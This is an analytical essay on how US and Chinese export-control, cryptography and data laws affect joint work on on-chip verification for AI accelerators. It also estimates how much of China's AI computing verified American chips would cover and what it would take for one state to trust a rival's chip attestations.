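# Chip Export Controls and Joint US-Chinese Work on On-Chip Verification

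## What American and Chinese engineers may legally build together

On-chip verification means building features into AI chips that let an outsider check where the chips are or what they are used for. The United States and China could use such features to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. But American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips for which researchers have proposed them, and the US government denies the best of those chips to China, whose own AI chips come mainly from Huawei. Engineers from the two countries who wanted to develop a verification feature together would spend most of their time exchanging specifications, design files, test results and reports of flaws. American export controls cover this exchange of knowledge as well as the chips. The controls are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's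 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The part that defines what the EAR cover, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, treats technology and software as "items" alongside hardware. Under that part, an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it goes, who receives it and what they will do with it.

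### Controlled knowledge and controlled people

The EAR cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and many items that foreigners make abroad. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, a foreign-made item falls under American jurisdiction if its maker used certain US software or technology, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. For AI accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models, the relevant entries on the control list are 3A090, which covers chips above set performance levels, and 3E001, which covers the technology to develop or produce them. BIS asserts jurisdiction over both anywhere in the world if they are produced with listed American tools, and over technology that a Chinese-headquartered company develops for producing a mask or a wafer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule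 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a BIS rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips kept this worldwide scope while removing most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers for chip exports.

A Chinese engineer's design files may be subject to American law even before an American joins the project. If the engineer sends them to a colleague in California, they become subject to it if they weren't already, because they are in the United States. Sending them back is then an export.

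It is less clear how much of a verification feature counts as accelerator technology. Under a general note, entry 3E001 controls the technology "required" for a listed chip, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. An attestation circuit signs statements about the chip's identity and state but does not make the chip faster, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the circuit's design belongs under the encryption entries, or under no entry. That argument weakens as the circuit becomes part of the accelerator, because files that show how it connects to the memory controllers and firmware of an Nvidia H200 are largely files about the H200.

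Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS defines release to include conversation and visual inspection that reveals controlled technology. Showing a controlled schematic to a Chinese doctoral student in Boston is therefore an export to China. A similar rule applies to laboratories in third countries, with exceptions for regular employees whom the laboratory has screened for contacts in embargoed states. Two gaps in the deemed-export rule help a security project. The rule does not cover compiled code, and encryption source code has its own definition of export, which includes sending the code abroad or to a foreign embassy but not showing it to a foreigner in the United States.

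The partner's identity can matter more than the technology. BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items, and Huawei has been on it since May 2019, according to the preamble to a later BIS rule on standards. Huawei's entry covers every item subject to the EAR, including items that other Chinese buyers could receive without a licence. It also covers many foreign-made items if Huawei is the buyer, consignee or end user, or if the items will go into something Huawei makes or orders. A joint team that included Huawei engineers could have a prototype made in Taiwan and still need a BIS licence to give it to them. The rules do not exempt work done for safety.

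An unlisted partner is safer, though BIS can list a company at any time, as it did with AMD's Chinese joint venture in 2019. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended that change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then BIS applies its older "legally distinct" standard. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains that under this standard the restrictions generally apply only to the listed party. Engineers might therefore lawfully work with a listed firm's majority-owned subsidiary in December 2026 but need a licence to do so by February 2027.

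Moving the work to a Chinese company's office in another country does not help much. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

Other limits apply to the American rather than the item. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* bars Americans from providing certain kinds of support without a licence, even when the item involved is outside the EAR. Without a licence, an American may not ship, transmit or service an item, or facilitate its shipment, knowing that it will be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese company's facility that makes advanced-node chips. Because the rule depends on what the facility makes,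 it also covers work on a simple security chip made there alongside advanced processors. BIS reviews licence applications for this work with a presumption of denial.

But the rule has generous exclusions for published information, fundamental research, and assembly, testing and packaging that leave the chip's technology level unchanged. It also excludes individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a group of friendly countries. The rule therefore mainly restricts Americans who work for or advise Chinese chipmakers. It doesn't apply to an Nvidia engineer, but that engineer's files are still subject to the EAR. Joint design with a Chinese university, done outside any factory, seems to fall outside the advanced-chip limits until someone sends the files for manufacture. A separate rule bans Americans from providing any service they know may assist a Chinese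 military-intelligence body, so a team would have to check whether that ban applies to each partner.

### The Ascend guidance

Under General Prohibition 10, nobody may sell, use, store, finance, transport or "otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it, or is about to. Lichtenbaum (2025), a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, notes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. Lichtenbaum writes that BIS used to apply the prohibition mainly to companies that had disclosed their own illegal shipments. In 2022 it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in violation of the controls, which put every company that might service them on notice. In May 2025 it did the same for Chinese AI chips.

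BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) presumes that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and any other chip above the 3A090 levels from a company headquartered in China, are the product of an export violation. Making such a chip very probably required American licences to send the design files to the factory and to send the finished chip back, so there was a violation unless someone obtained them. The warning applies to people in the United States and abroad, and penalties can include imprisonment. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* adds that none of the licence exceptions for advanced computing applies, because this prohibition requires its own waiver.

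Americans who want to work on a verification feature for an Ascend chip could still study one. BIS promises not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip "solely for the purpose of technical analysis or evaluation", and gives destructive testing as an example. An American laboratory could buy an Ascend, cut it open and look for a usable root of trust, the component and secret keys on which a chip's other security claims rest. But this is one agency's promise about enforcement, and it covers only finding out what an individual chip can do. A trial on a rack of Ascends running a real training job would be hard to fit within it.

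Building the feature is much riskier. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have told industry groups that they regard a software update as servicing the chip if the software supports the chip's use, and that supplying a part for a server containing such a chip also raises a problem. Firmware that lets an Ascend attest to its own state comes very close to that description. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis unclear, since someone who supplies a separate product is arguably not servicing the chip. A court might well agree, but an engineer would have to risk prosecution to find out. Designing a feature for a future Ascend is not obviously safer, because the prohibition also covers violations that are about to occur, and a companion provision bars negotiations to facilitate the forbidden dealings. The Entity List restrictions on Huawei also apply. In practice, Americans may examine an Ascend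 and publish what they find, but they would need BIS's authorisation to contribute code or hardware to it.

### What stays open

The EAR does not cover published information. BIS counts technology as published once someone has made it available without restricting its further spread, for instance on a public website or at an open conference. A manuscript sent to foreign co-authors also counts as published if the authors intend its contents to become public once a journal or conference accepts it. An American and a Chinese researcher can therefore write a paper together by email, provided they are free to publish what they put into it.

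The same provision covers open-source designs. Posting a design in a public repository counts as publication, and Huawei may download it like everyone else, but sharing it on a private branch that only the team can read does not count. Encryption software, however, stays subject to the EAR even when public, unless its source code meets a separate set of conditions. Since 2021, those conditions have required only an email notice, and only from projects that use non-standard cryptography, such as a scheme they invented themselves.

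The fundamental research exclusion covers results even before publication. It applies when the field ordinarily publishes and shares such results, the researchers intend to publish, and they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a journal does not have to accept the paper. The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs, so any confidential documentation Nvidia lends the team stays controlled. Hardware stays controlled too. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* limits the exclusion to technical data and says a project loses it by accepting a sponsor's right to approve publication or a citizenship limit on who may join. A verification project that either government took seriously would probably require some secrecy, at least about attacks, and the secret parts would fall outside the exclusion.

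Standards work has its own provision. After Huawei's listing, companies were inhibited by uncertainty over whether discussing unpublished technical information in a standards meeting was a violation if a listed firm was present. According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, BIS responded with guidance and several revisions, the latest in July 2024. The provision now covers both writing a standard and conformity assessment, which is testing whether products meet the standard. The standard must be public, or the participants must intend it to be.

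The technology they discuss must also fall into one of a few classes. BIS allows items too ordinary for the control list, items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, some spacecraft technology, and specified encryption software and technology for cryptographic functions. It does not include accelerator design technology. Engineers from Nvidia and Huawei may therefore discuss an attestation message's format, signatures and key handling on the same committee, but the Nvidia engineers may not explain how an H200 produces the message internally, beyond what is already public.

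### The Chinese side

China has its own version of most of these rules. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use goods, technologies and services, along with technical documents about them. When a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreign one, the law treats that as an export, which amounts to a deemed-export rule. Exporters must also apply for a licence if they know, or should know, that an unlisted item may endanger national security. In 2020 the commerce and science ministries added the design of cryptographic chips to their catalogue of technologies restricted for export. That entry may cover a root of trust, which is more or less a small cryptographic chip. The ministries have since revised the catalogue, so a team would have to check the current entry.

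Beijing also keeps lists of foreign organisations and uses them in bargaining. In April 2025 it barred exports of dual-use items to 16 American entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry has suspended the measure for two more months from 10 November, though Chinese exporters must still apply for a licence to supply those entities with dual-use items. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) describes a parallel pause for 11 American entities that the ministry had banned from trading with China and making new investments there. Both pauses end at about the same time as the American pause on the affiliates rule. The timing looks deliberate, because Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes the original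 American suspension as part of an exchange in which China held back its rare-earth controls of October 2025. A joint laboratory that depended on the present rules could plan only about a month ahead.

China's Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, reserves two classes of encryption, "core" and "common", for state secrets and puts them under strict state control. It leaves a third class, "commercial" encryption, to companies, including foreign ones. Commercial encryption that affects national security or the public interest can still need an import or export licence. Mass consumer products are exempt, but data-centre accelerators are not mass consumer products, so a jointly designed security chip could need Chinese permission to enter or leave China.

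Data is harder to share. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval, and other rules require a security assessment before "important data" leaves the country. BIS enforces export law, so location records or usage logs meant for BIS would plausibly need that approval. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, defines state secrets broadly, including secrets in science and technology. A Chinese engineer who described the layout of a state-run computing centre to American colleagues would take a serious personal risk.

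The Chinese rule that most directly affects security engineering is probably a 2021 regulation on vulnerabilities in network hardware and software. A product's maker must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Nobody may give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

### One project, step by step

Suppose an American university and a Chinese university, neither of them listed, design a small attestation module together, and Huawei engineers join when the work turns to Huawei's Ascend chips. Most legal commentary on the controls is written for exporters, cloud companies and chip buyers, and there seems to be no published legal analysis of AI safety cooperation between the two countries. The answers below therefore apply the text of the rules and are not settled law.

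Writing a public specification should not require an American licence, because the draft is a manuscript the team intends to publish and the ideas behind it are fundamental research. If Huawei's engineers take part, the standards provision covers the cryptographic discussion. The team has to keep confidential chip documentation out of the work. On the Chinese side, the legal risk is low for a generic protocol but rises if the Chinese authors draw on restricted cryptographic work.

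The team can post the module's design openly without a licence, subject to the encryption conditions. If it shares the same files privately, whether it needs a licence depends on how they are classified. A self-contained module would probably fall under the encryption rules, which have their own exceptions for many recipients. Files that integrate the module into an H200 are likely to need a licence as accelerator technology, and the team probably would not get one. BIS relaxed its policy on chip exports to China in January 2026, but this does not clearly help. The agency moved certain commercially available computing "commodities" to case-by-case review, and that term covers the chips but not the technology for designing them. Any unpublished file subject to the EAR needs a licence if it goes to Huawei.

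A prototype can stay fairly simple if the team keeps it separate from the accelerator. The team could start with an ordinary programmable chip, or have a small security chip made on an old manufacturing process. If the team uses a modern process, the factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer is approved or authorised. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption. If a Chinese factory makes the prototype, the Americans must also make sure the facility does not produce advanced-node chips. Putting the module into the accelerator would produce a 3A090 chip, which needs a licence for China.

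Testing on an H200 is easiest in the United States. A Chinese colleague may watch the test, since running a chip does not ordinarily reveal how to design one. The colleague may not read controlled source code or internal manuals. Remote access from China looks possible on a small scale. Since November 2026 BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of computing capacity. BIS describes the purpose as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) puts the ceiling under the relaxed China policy at 21,000 units per chip. Crossing the threshold would take more than 570 chips at that ceiling, and a test bench needs only a handful. However,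 the count covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers, so a bench inside a large commercial cloud could still fall under the rule.

An H200 tested in China must have been imported lawfully. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) sets out the licence conditions for these chips. The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, the applicant must document downstream users and disclose prospective remote users, and the licensee must prevent unauthorised third parties from logging in. The team's members would presumably have to appear in that paperwork. If the chip had been smuggled in, General Prohibition 10 would apply to it, as it does to an Ascend.

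The Americans can evaluate a single Ascend chip under BIS's undertaking. If they install the team's firmware to make the feature work, they are arguably servicing the chip and need authorisation. They might avoid this by publishing the module and leaving the Chinese engineers to adapt it to the Ascend on their own and publish the results. The Americans would then only read those results, without handling the chip or advising Huawei. Debugging hardware this way is slow, and it gives the Americans little first-hand reason to trust the result.

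Fixing flaws the team has found in private is the hardest step, because secrecy removes the protections that made the earlier steps easy. Under BIS's rules, research results do not count as intended for publication while the researchers accept restrictions on publishing them, but they qualify again when the restrictions end. During a 90-day embargo, for example, the team must treat the details as subject to the EAR. An unlisted university may still be able to receive them without a licence if they reveal nothing about accelerator design. Huawei may not receive them without a licence, and a patch for the Ascend raises the servicing problem again.

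Chinese law also blocks the exchange. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in Nvidia's H200 may tell Nvidia but not the American university, and one who finds a flaw in Huawei's Ascend may not tell any American until the flaw is public. Huawei must report the flaw to a Chinese ministry within two days of learning of it. An American partner would therefore have to assume that the ministry learns of an unrepaired weakness in the shared module long before the public does.

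BIS can license nearly everything barred on the American side, so a project that both governments wanted would face applications, delays and conditions. The controls come close to prohibiting a project that universities or companies start on their own once the work becomes private or involves an Ascend chip.

### Caution beyond the law

People also avoid work that the rules allow. Lichtenbaum suggests that companies find out whether their customers use Chinese accelerators anywhere in their operations, and obtain assurances if so. A company without a strong reason to deal with such customers will find it easier to avoid them. BIS encourages this by habitually giving industry groups broad readings of the rules orally, which leaves no official document to dispute. Chinese institutions also have reasons to hesitate. The Fudan analysis treats General Prohibition 10 as a threat to service providers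 as well as chip users, and warns that location checks could bring even research institutions' servers in Europe or Asia within reach of American regulators. A Chinese dean who shares that view might refuse a lawful project on attestation.

Some of this caution makes a university's legal position worse. A university worried about deemed exports may agree to a sponsor's demand that no Chinese nationals join the project. Under the test Berkeley Lab applies, accepting that limit forfeits the fundamental research exclusion, so the university then has to control technical data it could otherwise have shared with anyone.

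## How much of China's computing American chips would cover

An on-chip feature can help verify work only on the chip that contains it. If Nvidia and the other American designers built one into every AI accelerator they sold from next year, an inspector could learn something about the work done on those chips, but nothing about the work done on Huawei Ascends or on Nvidia chips sold earlier. Export law makes it hard for Americans to help put the same feature into an Ascend, so the value of building it into American chips depends on how much of each country's computing runs on new ones.

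Define a country's coverage C as

C = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

with one term for each type of chip. Here s is the type's share of the country's AI computing power, and f is the fraction of that type carrying a working feature. A feature works only if it is switched on, reports to the verifier, and resists forgery by the state that holds the chip.

Existing chips probably fail that last condition. Nvidia's H100 already contains a private key for signing statements, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think current chips are likely insecure against the most capable states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It predicts that on-chip mechanisms will have irreparable design flaws unless someone makes a major effort, perhaps replacing millions of chips, though it acknowledges that existing mechanisms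 might be good enough. On the pessimistic view, f is near zero for every existing chip, and so is coverage in both countries.

### China's stock

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Owners* explains that the group divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's stock by this measure at the end of 2025. The estimate includes the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips they bought, but not smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad.

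*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's data to attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" to China. These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than numbers of chips, because China has more than 1.12 million Nvidia H20s alone. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts about 1.5 million of them. Its figures for legally bought American chips and Huawei chips, converted to H100-equivalents, add up to 1.16 million, very close to the 1.12 million in *How to Catch a GPU*.

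China has a much larger share of the world's AI chips than of its AI computing power because many of China's chips are weak. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the export limits of the time, and 1.5 million H20s amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's newest data, gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% by computing power.

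Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the same newer estimate, published in October 2026 and drawn mainly from customs records. By this estimate, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Adding the chips left out of the 5% figure gives roughly the same share for China. Smuggled chips (660,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's median estimate) and chips from smaller Chinese makers (about 200,000 on ChinaTalk's estimate) would raise China's total from 1.12 million to just under 2 million, or nearly a tenth of the world total.

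For the coverage formula, the most useful breakdown is ChinaTalk's, which runs to about the end of 2025:

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

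A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk describes the total as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Legal purchases are the most certain figure because the sellers are public companies. Smuggling is much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two models. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing, and adjusts upward for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed,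 account for nearly 90% of the listed diversions, so the estimate would change substantially if either allegation proved wrong. Trade statistics offer some independent support. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

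The estimate for rented computing is the least certain. Most of it is in Southeast Asia, and ChinaTalk had to infer much of the total from reports of individual projects. ChinaTalk thinks latency probably prevents Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs. That isn't very convincing, since the chips in a training run mainly need fast links to each other and can be far from the engineers. BIS's November 2026 licence requirement for large-scale remote access is probably a bigger obstacle, and it may already be shrinking this part of the stock.

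Huawei accounted for about three quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, and the rest came from companies such as Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. The stock of Chinese-made computing is growing fast. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is nearly as much as all the Chinese-made computing in the table.

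### Working the formula

This estimate describes a future in which secure versions of equal power have replaced all legally sold American chips. It assumes that the feature works on 95% of the secure chips, which is generous, and on no Chinese-made or smuggled chips. A smuggled chip might contain the feature, but its owner has no reason to let it report. The shares for China come from ChinaTalk's medians.

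| Case | Share of computing on legal American chips | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all American designers take part | 100% (assumed) | 95% |
| United States, Google stays out | about 73% | 69% |
| China, chips on its own territory | 25% | 24% |
| China, including computing rented abroad | 52% | 50% |
| China, 90% of chips Chinese-made | 10% (assumed) | 9.5% |

The Google case is included because American chips include more than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Google has the equivalent of almost 4 million H100s in TPUs, its own chips. If American owners hold the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, or three quarters of the world's stock, TPUs make up more than a quarter of the American total. A verification feature that only Nvidia adopted would not cover TPUs or Amazon's own chips.

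The 24% estimate for China's territory is uncertain. It falls to 13% if every input is set to the end of its range that lowers the figure, and rises to 41% at the opposite ends. The result also depends on how computing is measured, and two corrections would raise the effective American share. ChinaTalk points out that the H20, despite its low score, is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, so American chips would matter more in an agreement about deploying AI than in one about training it. Huawei's chips also probably perform below their specifications because its software is immature.

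Including the computing that China rents abroad doubles the share of its computing that American chips would cover. But on-chip verification is least needed for rented chips, because they belong to companies in other countries, whose governments could inspect the data centres or order the owners to cut off a customer. Chips on Chinese territory are the harder problem for an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

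The share of China's computing that American chips would cover is falling. If China adds only Huawei's 2026 output, the legal American share of computing on its territory falls from 25% to 17%, and coverage falls from 24% to 16%. The 90% case in the table uses a forecast of China's domestic market reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The forecast is for sales, not the total stock of chips, but if sales stay near that level, the stock will approach it within a few years because new chips soon account for most of the computing. An American feature would then reach less than a tenth of the computing in China.

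Verification features on American chips would cover none of the computing at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, all on Huawei's Ascend chips, and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

### Waiting for old chips to disappear

The table describes an end state that Scher and Thiergart estimate would take two to five years to reach. That includes designing and manufacturing more secure chips and the time for them to make up most of the stock. A project that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between 2029 and early 2032.

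Once secure chips were on sale, they would soon provide most computing power, because total capacity is growing so fast. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continued and every new chip were secure, older chips would make up 30% of computing power after one year (1 ÷ 3.3) and 9% after two (1 ÷ 3.3²). Most of the two to five years would therefore be spent designing, testing and manufacturing a chip that both governments could trust.

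This calculation fits the United States, where nearly all the growth comes from new American chips, but China could keep using its old chips. Suppose China keeps everything it has, buys another 460,000 H100-equivalents of secure American chips, and adds one year of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. Legal American chips would be 29% of the computing on its territory, but only half of them would have the feature. With the same 95% reliability, f is 0.475 and coverage is 14%. If China bought no new American chips, coverage would stay at zero however long the United States waited.

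Retrofitting existing chips or servers with a separate secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure could help. Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of one to three years for this approach, known as a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The added processor can be slow and simple, so manufacturers could produce it faster than a new accelerator. But someone would have to find and physically access each old chip, and the holders of several hundred thousand smuggled chips would have to come forward.

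### Who would refuse

Under an agreement that relied only on American chips, China could eventually check up to 95% of the computing in the United States, while the United States could check about a quarter of the computing in China, a share that would shrink each year. An American administration seems very unlikely to sign such an agreement, and the Senate seems very unlikely to approve it.

Percentages can mislead here, though. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to break an agreement must be under control. By that test, the absolute size of the unchecked remainder is what matters, and China's is large. Its Chinese-made chips alone total 904,000 H100-equivalents, or 560,000 at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. Epoch AI describes 660,000 as comparable to what xAI, a leading American lab, had at the end of 2025. China could in principle run a frontier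 lab entirely on computing that the feature would not cover.

Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Nvidia remains dominant in China for training the most advanced models. An American supporter of the deal might therefore argue that watching the Nvidia chips would mean watching the most worrying work. This is a decent argument about how Chinese labs behave today, but a much weaker basis for an agreement, because a government that meant to cheat would move the forbidden training run to Ascend chips and accept the loss of speed.

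The absolute test also makes the deal look worse to Beijing. Two years after secure chips go on sale, the old American chips would be only 9% of the American stock but would equal about two thirds of all the computing in China. This assumes that the American and Chinese stocks start at Epoch's ratio of 72 to 10, that both grow by a factor of 3.3 each year, and that nobody scraps any chips. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably demand that the United States retire the old chips or open them to inspectors.

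China might refuse for other reasons too. A rival country's companies would supply the feature, which would be on some of China's best chips, and Chinese regulators have already raised security objections to the H20. China would also have to trust what American chips report about American data centres. If it did, it would gain more from the exchange than the United States would, so the United States has the stronger reason to refuse. To make the exchange roughly equal, the United States would have to insist on some way of checking Ascend chips as well.

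### Do the controls speed the move to Chinese chips?

If export controls push Chinese buyers towards Huawei, a verification feature on American chips could cover less of China's computing. There is good evidence that Chinese buyers have switched to domestic suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company had about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips before the controls shut it out. By the time Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026)). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts deliveries by Chinese makers at 1.65 million AI chips, and Li reports that their share passed 50% by July 2026. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects those two companies to dominate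 the market for AI servers. These figures are for sales, and the mix of chips already in use changes more slowly.

It is harder to say whether the controls caused the move. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip development has tracked tighter American controls, but the two would also correlate if both governments were reacting to the same rivalry. Huang has an obvious interest in blaming the controls. What Chinese companies did while they could still choose is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power after Washington tightened the rules on the H20 in 2025 and official Nvidia exports paused. Epoch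 AI attributes the change to that pause.

The opposing case is that Beijing would have built up its own chipmakers anyway. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China to create artificial demand for Huawei, for instance by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure, and concludes that American sales would make little difference to Huawei's growth. China's handling of the H200 fits this view. The United States moved to allow sales in December 2025, but Chinese companies were not allowed to order the chips until several months later, and then only for specific institutions and uses. This would also fit the view that Beijing had learned from years of controls not to depend on American suppliers, so it doesn't show which view is right.

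American controls also restrict how many chips China can make. Epoch AI says Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that leading AI chips need, and estimates that the company will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, that figure could stay around 1% through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Smugglers, rather than Huawei, met some of the demand that the controls blocked.

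The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Controls on finished chips have very probably raised the Chinese-made share of China's computing, because they removed the product that most buyers preferred. Whether the whole set of controls has raised the amount China makes is much less clear, since the limits on memory and manufacturing equipment tend to lower it. Scher and Thiergart, who suggest wider controls as a way to keep chips in fewer countries, concede that these might accelerate China's chip supply and say the extent is unclear. Coverage depends on the share, so the controls on finished chips are the ones that reduce how much of China's computing on-chip verification would cover.

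Selling China more H200-class chips now would not increase verification coverage unless someone later retrofitted them, because they predate any verification feature that could withstand attack by a state. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million of these chips, each with about the arithmetic power of an H100. If China bought them all, legal American chips would make up about 40% of the computing on its territory at the end of 2026 instead of 17%.

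## How a state could check a chip designed by its rival

Suppose an agreement bans certain large training runs, and the United States offers to prove its compliance with signed reports from the Nvidia chips in American data centres. China would have to decide whether to believe the reports. A valid signature shows that the signer held a particular secret key, but not who else holds the key or whether the chip measured its activity accurately before signing.

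*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100 signs such reports. The chip's root of trust depends on keys fused into it at manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware. It can then produce an attestation report whose signature traces back to Nvidia. Cloud customers use the report to confirm that the company renting them a chip cannot read their data. These customers distrust the cloud company but trust Nvidia. China would have to allow for the possibility that both companies were working with the American government against it.

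To rely on the reports, China would have to believe that the design has no hidden flaw, that the factory built the chip to that design, that nobody copied the keys, that later firmware doesn't falsify the reports, and that nobody has opened the device. Existing research only partly covers this situation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that hardware security research often assumes a dishonest factory but an honest designer.

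### The design and the factory

A flaw that the designer plants in a chip appears in every copy, and a careful designer would make it look like an ordinary mistake. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that the US National Security Agency is suspected of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, DES and a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Both standards were public, so if the suspicion is right, publishing a design is not enough to make it safe.

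Chinese engineers could look for such a flaw by reading the design's source code, feeding it unusual inputs, and proving mathematically that the circuit meets its specification. Such proofs suit small circuits. They take a lot of work and are hard to extend to complex hardware, though AI may reduce the work. A proof only checks the circuit against its specification, so it would not expose a weakness in the specification.

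An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far too many to check this way. Most proposals therefore try to confine everything that must be trusted to a small security module. Nvidia's chips are poorly suited to this because they have no region reserved for security and use a more general processor instead. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), that processor can reach everything else in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Nvidia appears to have formally verified its security logic, which helps, but an outsider would still have to understand a good part of the chip to know what the processor can do.

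The module must also actually control the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an open-source root of trust might be a decoy, present on the silicon but not properly connected to the rest of the chip. China would have to trace the module's links to the memory and the boot process, which requires some knowledge of the accelerator around it.

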